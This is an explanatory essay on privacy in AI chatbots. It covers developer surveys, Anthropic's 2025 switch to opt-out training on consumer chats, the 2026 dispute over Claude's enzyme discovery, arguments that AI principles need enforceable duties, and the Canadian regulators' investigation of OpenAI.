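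Homomorphic encryption would do more for the woman with the chatbot, because it lets a computer work on data that it cannot read. In a toy version, a clinic wants a contractor to add 52 and 38 without learning either number. The clinic secretly adds 1,000 to the first and 2,000 to the second, then sends 1,052 and 2,038. The contractor returns the sum, 3,090, and the clinic subtracts the 3,000 it added to get 90. Real schemes use much stronger mathematics and support multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to build almost any calculation.

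With a chatbot, her phone would encrypt the question, the company's computers would produce an encrypted answer, and only her phone could decrypt it. The company would have no readable copy to show a reviewer or give to a court.

Seven of the developers commented on the method, and they were overwhelmingly negative. Four doubted that it could work for AI models, and others mentioned its cost, its slowness and the lack of standards. Their doubts are reasonable. Calculating with encrypted numbers takes far longer than with ordinary ones. The usual schemes also hide each number behind a small random error that grows with every multiplication, so the computer must repeatedly stop to reduce it, and a large model needs billions of multiplications for each word it writes. The company would also lose the ability to screen messages for abuse or train on them, though users might see the loss of training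 as a benefit.

Federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the adjustments, had a better reputation, but few developers used it. Nine developers discussed it and five saw practical problems, particularly in deciding which attackers it should protect against. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, drew the most comments and was much more widely used. But it does not guarantee privacy, because software generates it from the original data and may reproduce sensitive features. Developers seem to choose methods largely for how easily they fit into existing work.

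Many developers also have no opportunity to use the advanced methods. Someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping site by paying for access to another company's model can't change how that company trained it. This probably explains some of the low use among the eleven interviewees who integrated AI into other products. It explains less of the low use among specialists. In a survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 11 of 12 information security and privacy staff said their companies used access controls against AI-related risks, but only four said their companies used privacy-enhancing technologies.

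### Legal requirements as the upper limit

A developer who wanted to spend three months on one of these methods would need approval. In *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people at 25 companies how they approached privacy in consumer AI products such as recommendation systems and chatbots. Most worked for North American or European companies, as researchers, engineers, designers or managers.

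When the interviewers asked what privacy meant for a particular product, 14 people talked about leaks and unauthorised access, and ten about linking data to individuals. Only two mentioned reusing data for a purpose the user had not agreed to, which is the main worry when a company trains on chats. None discussed attacks that reconstruct training data from a finished model, but the interviewers deliberately avoided suggesting examples, so the interviewees may have known about such attacks without mentioning them. The emphasis on leaks fits an older interview study by Hadar and colleagues. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026), a study of interface designers, summarises that work and reports that developers described privacy in security terms, which led them to think mostly of threats from outside the company.

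Legal compliance was the most common motive for privacy work, mentioned by 19 of the 35. Nine mentioned business reasons, such as standing out from competitors, and five mentioned a personal wish to build responsible products. Compliance gave people who cared about privacy an argument that colleagues found hard to reject. But six people said it also limited this work, because discussion ended once a product met the legal requirements. One lead designer said that when she asked whether a product addressed users' concerns, she was told that it met the requirements. She replied that "the bare minimum is not very good".

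The drawbacks of doing more to protect privacy were easier to see than the benefits. Nineteen people described extra engineering work, such as more complicated data systems and long waits for approval. Nine said their teams put features and user experience first, and seven said privacy protections made models perform worse. Seven also saw a drawback for their careers. One technical lead explained that people who do privacy work properly finish fewer projects and so get promoted more slowly.

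Five participants said that privacy belonged to another team. One, a software engineer, said the company had a legal team for that and that the engineers "don't really look at" users' privacy. Three others felt powerless because the people who understood the problem did not make the decisions.

Some teams nevertheless did more than the law required. One dropped a product idea because it would have reused personal data without consent. Another company deleted the records of customers who had stopped using its service, even though its data scientists lost useful historical data. These examples support the claim that developers care about privacy, but Lee's team recruited people who already had experience of privacy work, so a random sample of developers would probably show less concern.

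Help from employers was usually too general. Eighteen people had received privacy training, which one software engineer described as "nothing but a general concept". Eleven could consult privacy or legal experts, but first had to recognise that they had a question. Nine struggled to work out what the rules meant for their product. One technical lead gave the example of a zip code, which looks harmless but can reveal a person's race in a segregated city.

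Five people sometimes decided for themselves that a project needed little privacy discussion, for instance because it built on an approved product. That reasoning is risky because an extension can use existing data in a new way, as when a chatbot's memory feature draws on stored conversations.

Later work mostly supports Lee's findings. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and companies had made the work more routine, but training, support and tools suited to particular products were still lacking. Lee's study fits their selection criteria, so the review is not fully independent confirmation. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, and only two of the 161 papers ran controlled experiments.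 About 80% of the papers included people from the United States, while only nine included anyone from Asia. Dozens of small studies reporting the same complaints are good evidence that these complaints are common in Western companies, but they can't establish what causes the problems.

*Privy* (2025), from Lee's own research group, still describes companies that keep privacy work in separate departments, so products go back and forth between teams for correction. However, *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), from a different group, notes that companies often pass responsibility for compliance to technical staff because they have to write the code. Even privacy engineers, whose job is to turn legal requirements into technical instructions, often have to concentrate on baseline compliance. Developers may therefore have little say over what counts as enough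 privacy but still have to deliver it.

The same paper describes a laboratory study in which participants could consult a privacy expert while they worked but were reluctant to do so. People have less reason to ask for help in a laboratory task with no real users than in a product launch, but the result suggests that providing expertise will not be enough by itself.

Managers also see the division of responsibility differently. In Baldwin's survey, 61 managers and executives of AI projects said who was responsible for making sure teams followed ethics principles, and could choose more than one answer. About 64% chose the development team, the same share chose upper management, and 43% chose the legal and compliance team. Some managers may therefore be relying on developers who assume that the lawyers are taking care of privacy.

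Some practitioners find ethics requirements helpful. Of 34 requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do before engineers build it, 20 said ethics requirements improved their projects and ten said they got in the way. These requirements were about AI ethics in general, not just privacy, and the analysts don't have to write the code. Still, their answers suggest that ethics requirements can bring benefits as well as the burdens developers describe.

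### What developers know about the principles

Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 100 AI practitioners for *Ethics in the Age of AI* and found that most were reasonably familiar with AI ethics, mainly because of workplace rules and policies. Privacy and security was the principle most of them knew.

Applying the principles is harder. *Ethics in AI through the practitioner's view* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review that identified vague principles and a lack of ethical knowledge as the main obstacles. It also cites interviews with 23 practitioners who felt overwhelmed by their responsibility for the principles, which left some people with far more of the work than others.

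The survey by Baldwin's team is the broadest of these studies, covering 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of the 307 with experience of developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and the right to privacy, and 88% with accountability and responsibility. Managers were the most familiar with every principle. Information security and privacy staff were the least familiar with most principles, apart from privacy and the prevention of harm, but only 13 of them took part, so their figures could easily change with a different sample.

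Differences between jobs turned out to matter much less than differences between people in the same job. Baldwin's team measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation that lies between groups:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between roles}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between roles}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within roles}}}$$

Job role accounted for 2.9% of the variation in people's familiarity with the principles and 15.5% of the variation in how often they considered ethics in their work. Both shares are modest, but the difference suggests that the demands of a job affect what people do more than what they know. Two software developers chosen at random differ almost as much in their familiarity as a developer and a manager do, so developers taking the same training course would start with very different levels of knowledge.

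The strongest predictor of familiarity with ethics principles was familiarity with AI laws and governance frameworks. On scales from 1 to 5, each extra point of familiarity with laws and frameworks went with about 0.42 of a point more familiarity with ethics principles. A separate analysis used a statistical procedure to select the most useful predictors from 141 candidates. Familiarity with the EU AI Act ranked first, with a coefficient of 0.154, closely followed by a positive view of regulation, at 0.152.

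A predictor helps to guess a value but need not cause it. Baldwin's paper sometimes claims causation, as when it concludes that knowledge of governance initiatives "drives ethical practice". The survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot establish the direction of any effect. Learning about the AI Act may teach people the principles behind it. But people who already care about ethics may be more likely to read the Act, and an employer's good training course may teach both. People who generously rate themselves "moderately familiar" with most things will also score well on both scales.

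Two other results in the survey show why it is risky to treat these figures as evidence of cause. The strongest predictor of familiarity with the governance initiatives themselves was using Google Cloud AI, a commercial service that probably doesn't teach its users about the law. European participants knew the AI Act best, yet on average they were the least familiar with every ethics principle except privacy. If learning about the Act taught people the principles, Europeans should have been more familiar with them, unless something else about the European sample lowered their familiarity.

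All of these surveys rely on what volunteers said about themselves. Pant's team advertised on social media for about three months and got 17 usable responses, so it recruited the other 83 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Baldwin's sample included 276 people from Prolific and 138 from online forums. The recruitment material didn't mention ethics, which should have reduced the number of people who joined because they already cared about it. But 120 of the 450 people recruited through Prolific did not finish, and people who lost interest in a long ethics questionnaire may also pay less attention to ethics at work.

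About 68% of the AI developers said they always or often considered ethics principles. Nobody checked these answers against the developers' code or meetings, and people tend to overstate behaviour they think others will approve of. When asked what went into the ethics statements in research papers, one AI researcher answered "Honestly I lie" and described repeating the same two sentences about there being no risk.

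## Companies say using the data improves AI and users can opt out

The managers and lawyers who choose the defaults have a stronger case than the engineers' complaints suggest. Companies can use real conversations to learn which answers help people and to find the few users who are trying to commit fraud or worse. Users who don't want to contribute their conversations can turn a setting off. When users do contribute, the company filters out sensitive details and limits who can see the rest.

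Anthropic made most of this argument in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), when it began training on ordinary users' chats unless they opted out. It wrote that users are "always in control of this setting", and OpenAI similarly tells its users that they control their data. Google has people review Gemini chats, also to improve the answers.

### What a conversation is worth to the company

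Anthropic gives debugging as an example. Suppose a programmer pastes in code that crashes. The chatbot suggests a fix, she replies that the code still crashes, and the chatbot suggests another. She thanks it and moves on. The company now has a real problem, a bad answer, a better answer and a fairly reliable sign of which is better. Otherwise it would have to pay an expert to invent a problem and grade the answers. With many thousands of such examples, engineers can train the next model to favour the kind of answer that worked.

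The argument is weaker for the woman who asked about her partner's multiple sclerosis. A programmer can test code by running it, but she can't easily tell whether a medical answer is right, and she might well thank the chatbot for a reassuring mistake. The company could still learn from her chat that people in her position find the first answer too technical. Most of the benefit would go to strangers, which some users consider a good reason to share.

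The size of the benefit is unclear. Anthropic said that users who took part would help future models improve at "coding, analysis, and reasoning", but it did not quantify the improvement. It also did not explain why chats from volunteers would not be enough.

### Finding rare abuse

The safety argument is that abuse is rare, so a company must examine many conversations to find any. Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If the 0.002% refers to the whole sample, that is about five conversations.

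A handful of users can still do damage. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and it drew on those cases when it revised its rules. *Anthropic Claims It Stopped Suspected Bioweapons Research Conducted With Claude* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the company's threat intelligence team also described five cases of suspected biological misuse, including a request for a large survey of peptides in animal venom. An honest pharmacologist might ask for the same thing, so readers largely have to trust Anthropic's judgement of what the person intended.

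These cases are good reasons to scan conversations but weaker reasons to train on everyone's, because Anthropic can already use flagged conversations even if the user has opted out. According to *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), it may also train its safety team's models on those conversations.

Without wider permission, the safety team lacks data from harmless conversations. Anthropic said that the extra data would make its detection systems "less likely to flag harmless conversations". If one conversation in 50,000 breaks the rules (the 0.002% above) and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 500 harmless conversations for each one that breaks the rules. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that number to about 50. Because Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, a better detector also protects privacy by reducing the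 number of harmless conversations that could be kept that long.

Volunteers could supply many of the harmless examples, but perhaps not the most useful ones, which look suspicious to a detector. A novelist researching a poisoning, for example, might be less willing than most people to donate her chats.

### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic trained on a user's chats only if the user had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on new and resumed chats unless the user opted out. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including programming sessions in Claude Code.

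| | Training allowed | Training refused |
|---|---|---|
| New and resumed chats | May train future models | Not used for general training |
| Retention | Five years | 30 days |
| Chats flagged for safety review | May train safety models | May train safety models |
| Chats rated with a thumbs up or down | Kept for up to five years | Kept for up to five years |

Anthropic said keeping data for five years instead of 30 days would support model development and safety work. It also said it would use automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, would not sell users' data to third parties, and would not use deleted conversations for future training.

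The last two rows of the table are easy to miss. If the woman had refused training but clicked thumbs-down because the answer about her partner was poor, Anthropic could keep the entire conversation for up to five years. If she resumed an older chat to ask one more question, its messages from before the change would presumably come under the new terms too, because Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as data it may use.

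Existing users initially had until 28 September to decide, according to *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), a news report from the day of the announcement. Anthropic later extended the deadline to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

Users made this choice in a pop-up window about updated terms. It had a large Accept button and, beneath it, a smaller switch labelled "You can help improve Claude", which was on by default. Critics said that people would press Accept, as they do with most notices, and agree to training on their data without noticing the switch.

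Anthropic described the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". It put that choice in front of users, which is better than leaving a switch deep in a settings menu. But according to Wheeler, users already had the same choice. The change altered the result for those who only clicked Accept, who are probably a large share of users. Few of the British users surveyed by Malki and colleagues had opted out of training. A pop-up should lead more people to do so. The share of Claude users who turned the switch off would be the best evidence of how many noticed it, and Anthropic has that figure.

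Companies could ask users whether their chats may be used without preselecting an answer. Two equally large buttons, one for yes and one for no, would have served Anthropic's stated aim of giving people a choice, but probably would have brought in fewer chats. That would be a real loss for the company if it is right that the data improves its AI. Its need for data therefore conflicts with its promise of control in the design of a single window.

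Wheeler also found that Anthropic had claimed a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society, which covers almost anything an AI company might want to do with a chat. The update also linked to a separate privacy policy for people who don't use Claude. That policy would presumably cover the partner, but he may not know he has a reason to read it.

Anthropic has revised its consumer privacy policy since then but kept the default. In January 2026 it made two minor changes, one of them a link to a new policy on consumer health data. A larger revision took effect on 8 July, adding details about connected apps and longer tasks and a section on verification data, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) called it the most substantive revision since September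 2025. Under the July version Anthropic may still train on chats unless users opt out, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, and the exception for flagged content remains.

Users have some finer controls. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the training switch is on. It also leaves out the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies them into the conversation. A user could therefore leave training on for programming questions and open an incognito chat to ask about a diagnosis, but she would have to remember to do so before she started typing.

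### Why organisations get better terms

None of the 2025 changes applied to customers on commercial contracts. Anthropic's list of exempt services included Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education and its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic does not train on what these customers submit unless they agree. OpenAI adopted a similar policy in March 2023, when it stopped training on API customers' data by default.

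Pro and Max subscribers pay and still get the consumer terms, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. Organisations also have lawyers who read the contract. A hospital or a bank has legal duties towards the people in its files, and its lawyers will not sign an agreement that lets a supplier reuse those files. It may also be buying thousands of accounts, which it can take to a competitor. An individual has no such leverage, because the company will hardly notice one cancelled subscription.

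So the same sentence about the partner's illness gets different protection depending on the account, though the illness is equally private either way. By default, Anthropic could not train on the sentence if the woman typed it into her employer's Claude account, but it could if she typed it into her own, unless she had turned off the training setting.

The exemption also shows that training on chats is not technically necessary for answering questions. Anthropic can evidently run a profitable line of business, or at least one it is keen to expand, without training on its business customers' chats. A company could reply that business customers benefit from models improved by consumers' chats, and that everyone's models would improve more slowly if everyone had the business terms. That may be true, but it would also mean that individuals, who have the least bargaining power, contribute data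 to a product that organisations use on better terms.

Organisations can't get everything they want, but AI companies seem to listen to them. In November 2026, Anthropic softened its data retention policy for business use of its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, so that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026). Consumers have no comparable option, though in 2025 they got ten more days to decide.

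### The dispute over an enzyme

Terms of service matter only if the company keeps to them, and a dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed how hard that is to check. On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, instances of the model working on their own, had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system resembled CRISPR, the repeating pattern in bacterial DNA that led to modern gene editing. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system's function was still unknown.

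Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. It had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Carl Zimmer reported this in The New York Times, and The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

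Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre's worry that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He told the Times that it was important to raise the possibility, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026).

Hunt (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

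Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The statement about training rules out that the model learned the idea from Mestre's chats, and the statement about access rules out that an employee read them.

An innocent explanation is quite plausible. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Two groups searching similar data for odd patterns may easily find the same one.

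The assurance about training is harder to interpret, because Anthropic had spent a year asking consumers for permission to train on their chats. The two are compatible if Anthropic had not used the chats it had permission to use, or if the statement concerned only the model that ran the search. If it meant that no version of Claude had ever learned from users' chats, then Claude became one of the strongest models available without them, which weakens the argument that companies need them. It is unclear from Anthropic's statement which reading is right.

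Whether Anthropic could train on the Copenhagen team's chats also depends on which accounts the team used. Under a university's commercial contract, Anthropic would have had no default right to do so. In personal accounts with the training switch left on, it would have had that right from the autumn of 2025, and the team would have agreed to what Mestre feared.

Other biologists can look for the repeats themselves, though that would only confirm that the pattern exists. Mestre's saved chats should show what his team told Claude and when. Neither check would show whether the text ever entered a training set.

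The Copenhagen team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the giant viruses in which it found them, and this nickname makes an indirect test possible. If a version of Claude from before September 2026 connected the word with those enzymes without web access, that would suggest the team's unpublished material had reached the model. Failure to make the connection would prove little, because a model can absorb an idea without being able to repeat the word for it.

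Anthropic has published some information about how much people guided the work. According to its technical report, the search ran "without human intervention", but in a second phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". To judge how far people steered the search, a reviewer would need the first prompt and the full logs of the agents' work.

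To check the two assurances about transcripts, an auditor would have to search the training data for the team's material and examine the records of which employees could open users' chats. Anthropic controls both. Mestre is stopping all use of Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

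## Regulators and critics say principles need enforceable duties

A set of AI principles would not let Mestre inspect Anthropic's training records. A patient who suspected a hospital of misusing his files could complain to a regulator or sue, and either could force the hospital to produce its records. Some critics think this difference explains much of the gap between AI principles and practice. They mostly agree with the principles but object that nobody can make a company follow them.

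### The comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, developed this complaint by comparing AI development with medicine. By then at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these closely resembled the four principles of medical ethics (respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and acting justly). Mittelstadt argued that the resemblance was less encouraging than it seemed, because AI developers lack four things that make principles work reasonably well in medicine: a shared aim, a long professional history, known ways to turn principles into daily practice, and legal accountability.

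Doctors and patients want roughly the same thing, the patient's health, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to put their patients' interests first. Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation also stops hospitals and drug companies from sacrificing patients to budgets or profits. An AI company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. When an engineer and a product manager argue about whether a chatbot should remember a diagnosis, neither has a duty to put the person diagnosed first, so the outcome depends largely on who has more influence.

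This contrast still holds in 2026. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its business had become a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a social goal as well as profit, controlled by a non-profit foundation. But Delaware law, which governs such companies, doesn't let a chatbot's users sue the directors for neglecting the social goal. Pew found that many users now ask chatbots for medical advice, which chatbots give without the duties that doctors have.

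Some of medicine's ethical rules were written in response to disasters. Judges set out the Nuremberg Code of 1947 in their verdict on Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. A national commission wrote the Belmont Report of 1978 after the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Both made clearer what doctors must not do to the people they study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history. They are also further from the people they affect. A surgeon sees a patient's complications, but an engineer who designs a chatbot's memory feature will never meet the user's partner whose diagnosis it saved.

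The history of medicine also suggests that principles are weak without enforcement. The Nuremberg Code required voluntary consent, yet the Tuskegee study continued for another 25 years, until 1972. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required ethics review of federally funded research on people. The Act also set up the commission that later wrote the Belmont principles, which doctors now learn.

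AI companies have gained some experience since 2019, and the review by Deng and colleagues found that work on responsible AI had become more routine. But routine work is still far from a shared account of what a good AI developer does.

Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks well-tested methods for turning principles into practice. A company that promises to respect privacy must turn the promise into a rule, such as "do not keep health details longer than necessary", and then into a technical requirement, such as "delete messages tagged as medical after 30 days". People who agree on the promise can reasonably disagree at either step, so each step needs its own defence. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and professional boards to settle such disagreements. When Mittelstadt wrote, engineers had design methods for taking values into account, but researchers had mostly tried them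 in universities.

This contrast has probably weakened the most. Engineers now have better tools for protecting personal data, including differential privacy, which provides a mathematical guarantee. But these tools don't determine which information needs protection. OpenAI tried to keep "sensitive or private information" out of ChatGPT's answers, but Canadian regulators found that its categories were narrower than the legal definition of personal information, which also covers opinions and rumours about a person.

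Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the right to practise and may have to pay damages, whereas someone expelled from one of the main professional bodies for computing can go on working as before. As evidence that this difference matters, Mittelstadt cited a study which found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. Codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. Most of this research concerns ordinary workplace misconduct, so applying it to the design of AI systems requires some extrapolation.

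But Mittelstadt made an exception for privacy, noting that data protection law already governed privacy violations. His claim that AI developers face no comparable legal accountability was therefore weakest for privacy. There, it is more useful to ask whether the existing law is specific enough and whether regulators have the power to enforce it.

Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He also wanted independent audits and for AI ethics to address whole businesses, because employers limit what individual developers can do. A licence might have helped the engineer who objected to the chatbot's memory feature, since she could have told her manager that approving it would put her right to work at risk. Mittelstadt acknowledged that licensing such a varied workforce would be difficult, and in most countries software developers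 still don't need a licence.

### Whether principles delay the law

Some critics go further and argue that principles do harm. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argued in 2019 that companies' guidelines encourage legislators to think that self-regulation is enough. In 2022 the researcher Luke Munn called AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless, and a distraction from more effective work. Mittelstadt found the charge that principles delay regulation "difficult to dismiss", because signing a code that nobody enforces costs a company nothing and can improve its reputation immediately.

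Defenders of guidelines, including the philosopher Björn Lundgren, reply that guidelines still set expectations and help prepare for legislation. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published promises. For example, OpenAI said ChatGPT would avoid proactively remembering health details, and researchers could compare that assurance with what the system saved. Guidelines also let people debate wording before legislators have to choose it.

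The history of privacy law supports this reply. Canada's main privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) of 2000, takes its central principles from a voluntary code that the Canadian Standards Association published in 1996. The 1973 code of fair information practices shaped the US Privacy Act of 1974, though that law binds only federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.

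A voluntary code can also keep its weaknesses when it becomes law. Some clauses of the Canadian code use the word "should", which PIPEDA treats as a recommendation. One such clause recommends setting minimum and maximum periods for keeping data, though regulators still cited it against OpenAI.

The charge that companies' principles delay legislation is hard to prove, because it depends on what legislators would have done without them. Lobbying records or ministers' papers could provide evidence, but Mittelstadt supported the charge mainly by citing other scholars' arguments. The evidence that unenforced codes change little is stronger. A defender of guidelines could accept that evidence and still value the guidelines as early drafts of law.

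### How the law turns a principle into a duty

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the organisation in charge of personal data responsible for following the regulation's principles for handling it, and requires the organisation to "be able to demonstrate compliance". If a company promised only to respect privacy, a critic would have to show that it had kept the partner's diagnosis too long, but under Article 5(2) the company must be able to show how long it keeps such messages and why. If it can't, it is in breach even if nobody was harmed. Fines for breaking the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

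Accountability is the first of PIPEDA's ten principles. An organisation is responsible for the personal information it controls, must appoint someone to oversee compliance, and must put policies into practice. In Bovens's terms, both laws oblige a company to explain itself, and both name a forum that can question it.

The duty to demonstrate compliance means little without definite rules to comply with. Three of the GDPR's rules are particularly relevant to why stated principles often fail to shape practice.

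**Purpose limitation** means that an organisation must collect data for specific, stated purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The woman sent the diagnosis to get an answer, so storing the chat for her to reread fits that purpose, but selling it to an insurer clearly does not. Training a later model on it is harder to judge. A company can avoid that question by listing training as a purpose from the start, so the rule's strength depends on how specific regulators require the stated purposes to be. Even so, the rule covers changes of purpose, which Nissenbaum's five parameters miss.

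**Data minimisation** means using only the data that the purpose requires. To explain what the next year might be like, the chatbot needs the illness, the drug and perhaps the partner's age, but not his first name. The company can't stop her from typing the name, but it can remove it before storing the message or training on it. A vague purpose weakens this rule too, because almost any detail might help to "improve AI".

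A **legal basis** is one of the six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data, such as consent, the need to carry out a contract, or legitimate interests that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Health data also need a further justification, most obviously explicit consent, which would have to come from the partner because the illness is his. The woman needs no legal basis because the GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but that exemption does not cover the company.

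The company has no practical way to ask him. It might argue that the text no longer concerns an identifiable person once its filters have removed the identifying details, but that depends on how well the filters work. His post on the open patients' forum is different, because the GDPR relaxes its special rule on health data when the person has "manifestly made public" the data. This would not help the company if a friend had posted the diagnosis.

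Canadian law gives companies less choice. PIPEDA generally requires consent unless a specific exception applies, and it has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. As a result, consent was the hardest issue when Canadian regulators investigated ChatGPT.

### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

In April 2023 the federal privacy commissioner's office began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. The following month it replaced that case with a joint investigation involving the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026. According to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), investigators interviewed OpenAI employees, studied the company's written submissions and tested ChatGPT in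 a laboratory.

The regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, but OpenAI had retired both by the time the findings appeared, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The company also refused a request to inspect its systems, so the regulators couldn't directly test how well its safeguards worked. Even with a legal duty in place, they had to rely heavily on the company's own account.

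The regulators asked seven questions:

| Question | Main finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Was the purpose appropriate? | Yes, but OpenAI collected too much personal information from the web |
| Did people consent? | OpenAI did not obtain valid consent |
| Was OpenAI open about its data? | It did not make clear that sources included forums and social media |
| Was the information accurate? | OpenAI had not measured the accuracy of answers about individuals |
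| Could people see, correct or delete their data? | Not adequately, and often only if OpenAI could link the data to them alone |
| Did OpenAI limit how long it kept data? | It launched without a final policy and had no schedule for raw web data |
| Was OpenAI accountable? | No, because it launched before dealing with known problems |

Quebec's regulator made no finding on openness or accuracy, because its law differs, and based its decision on consent on different rules.

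More than 99% of the text in the first stage of training came from the public web. OpenAI argued that models need informal conversation to learn how people use language, and that its datasets were not indexed by person. The regulators agreed that varied text was useful, but did not accept that OpenAI had no less intrusive way to build the models. They pointed out that it had since developed a tool for masking personal details in training data. This reasoning depends partly on hindsight, because the later tool does not show that OpenAI could have built an equally good one before it trained GPT-3.5.

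The regulators' argument on consent was stronger. OpenAI said it had implied consent to use public web pages because training brings large benefits, it could not contact everyone mentioned, and it published notices. It also cited an Alberta court decision that people who post without privacy settings should expect search engines to index their posts. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators replied that a search engine leads people to an existing page, while ChatGPT generated new text and could get facts about people wrong. Someone who described his symptoms on a patients' forum years before ChatGPT's launch could not have expected that use. If somebody else posted the details, he may not have known they were online.

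The findings on users' chats were more favourable to OpenAI. All four regulators accepted that training on some chats was a proportionate way to improve the answers, given the safeguards, but three found that OpenAI needed express consent, meaning a clear and specific agreement. Account holders saw a warning about sensitive information only once, and people using the free version without an account saw it only after getting their first answer. OpenAI's filter at the time removed certain identifiers but could leave opinions or facts about other people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that these could reveal someone else's health condition, which is the partner's situation.

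OpenAI told the regulators that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training by October 2023. The regulators did not treat this as evidence of consent, because many users did not know about the practice and, until April 2024, users who opted out through the settings also lost their chat history.

OpenAI cited its privacy officer, staff training, security procedures and outside testing as evidence of accountability. The regulators recognised these efforts but found that the company had released ChatGPT without first establishing how accurate the chatbot's statements about people were or finishing a retention policy. They quoted an OpenAI co-founder who told MIT Technology Review that factual accuracy was the company's "biggest concern" before the launch, and that the model seemed good enough because it compared well with others. OpenAI argued that the quotation should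 not count against it. The remark is fair evidence that the company knew about the problem, though an informal comment to a journalist can't show everything that staff considered.

### What OpenAI agreed to do

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the law in most respects. It nevertheless described changes it had already made and promised others. A spokesperson called the process "collaborative", according to the news site paNOW. In several cases, OpenAI's measures differed from what the regulators had recommended:

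| Regulators' recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting training text from sources with a lot of personal information, such as forums and social media | Mask names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training |
| Show a permanent, prominent notice about sharing sensitive information | Warn users without accounts before their first question on the web version, by 6 August 2026, and publish a blog post for Canadians |
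| Measure the accuracy of personal information in answers | Test newer models on factual questions, including questions about people, and use web search to provide sources |
| Set retention rules, including for raw web data | Adopt formal rules, lock away retired datasets and report on the controls by 6 November 2026 |

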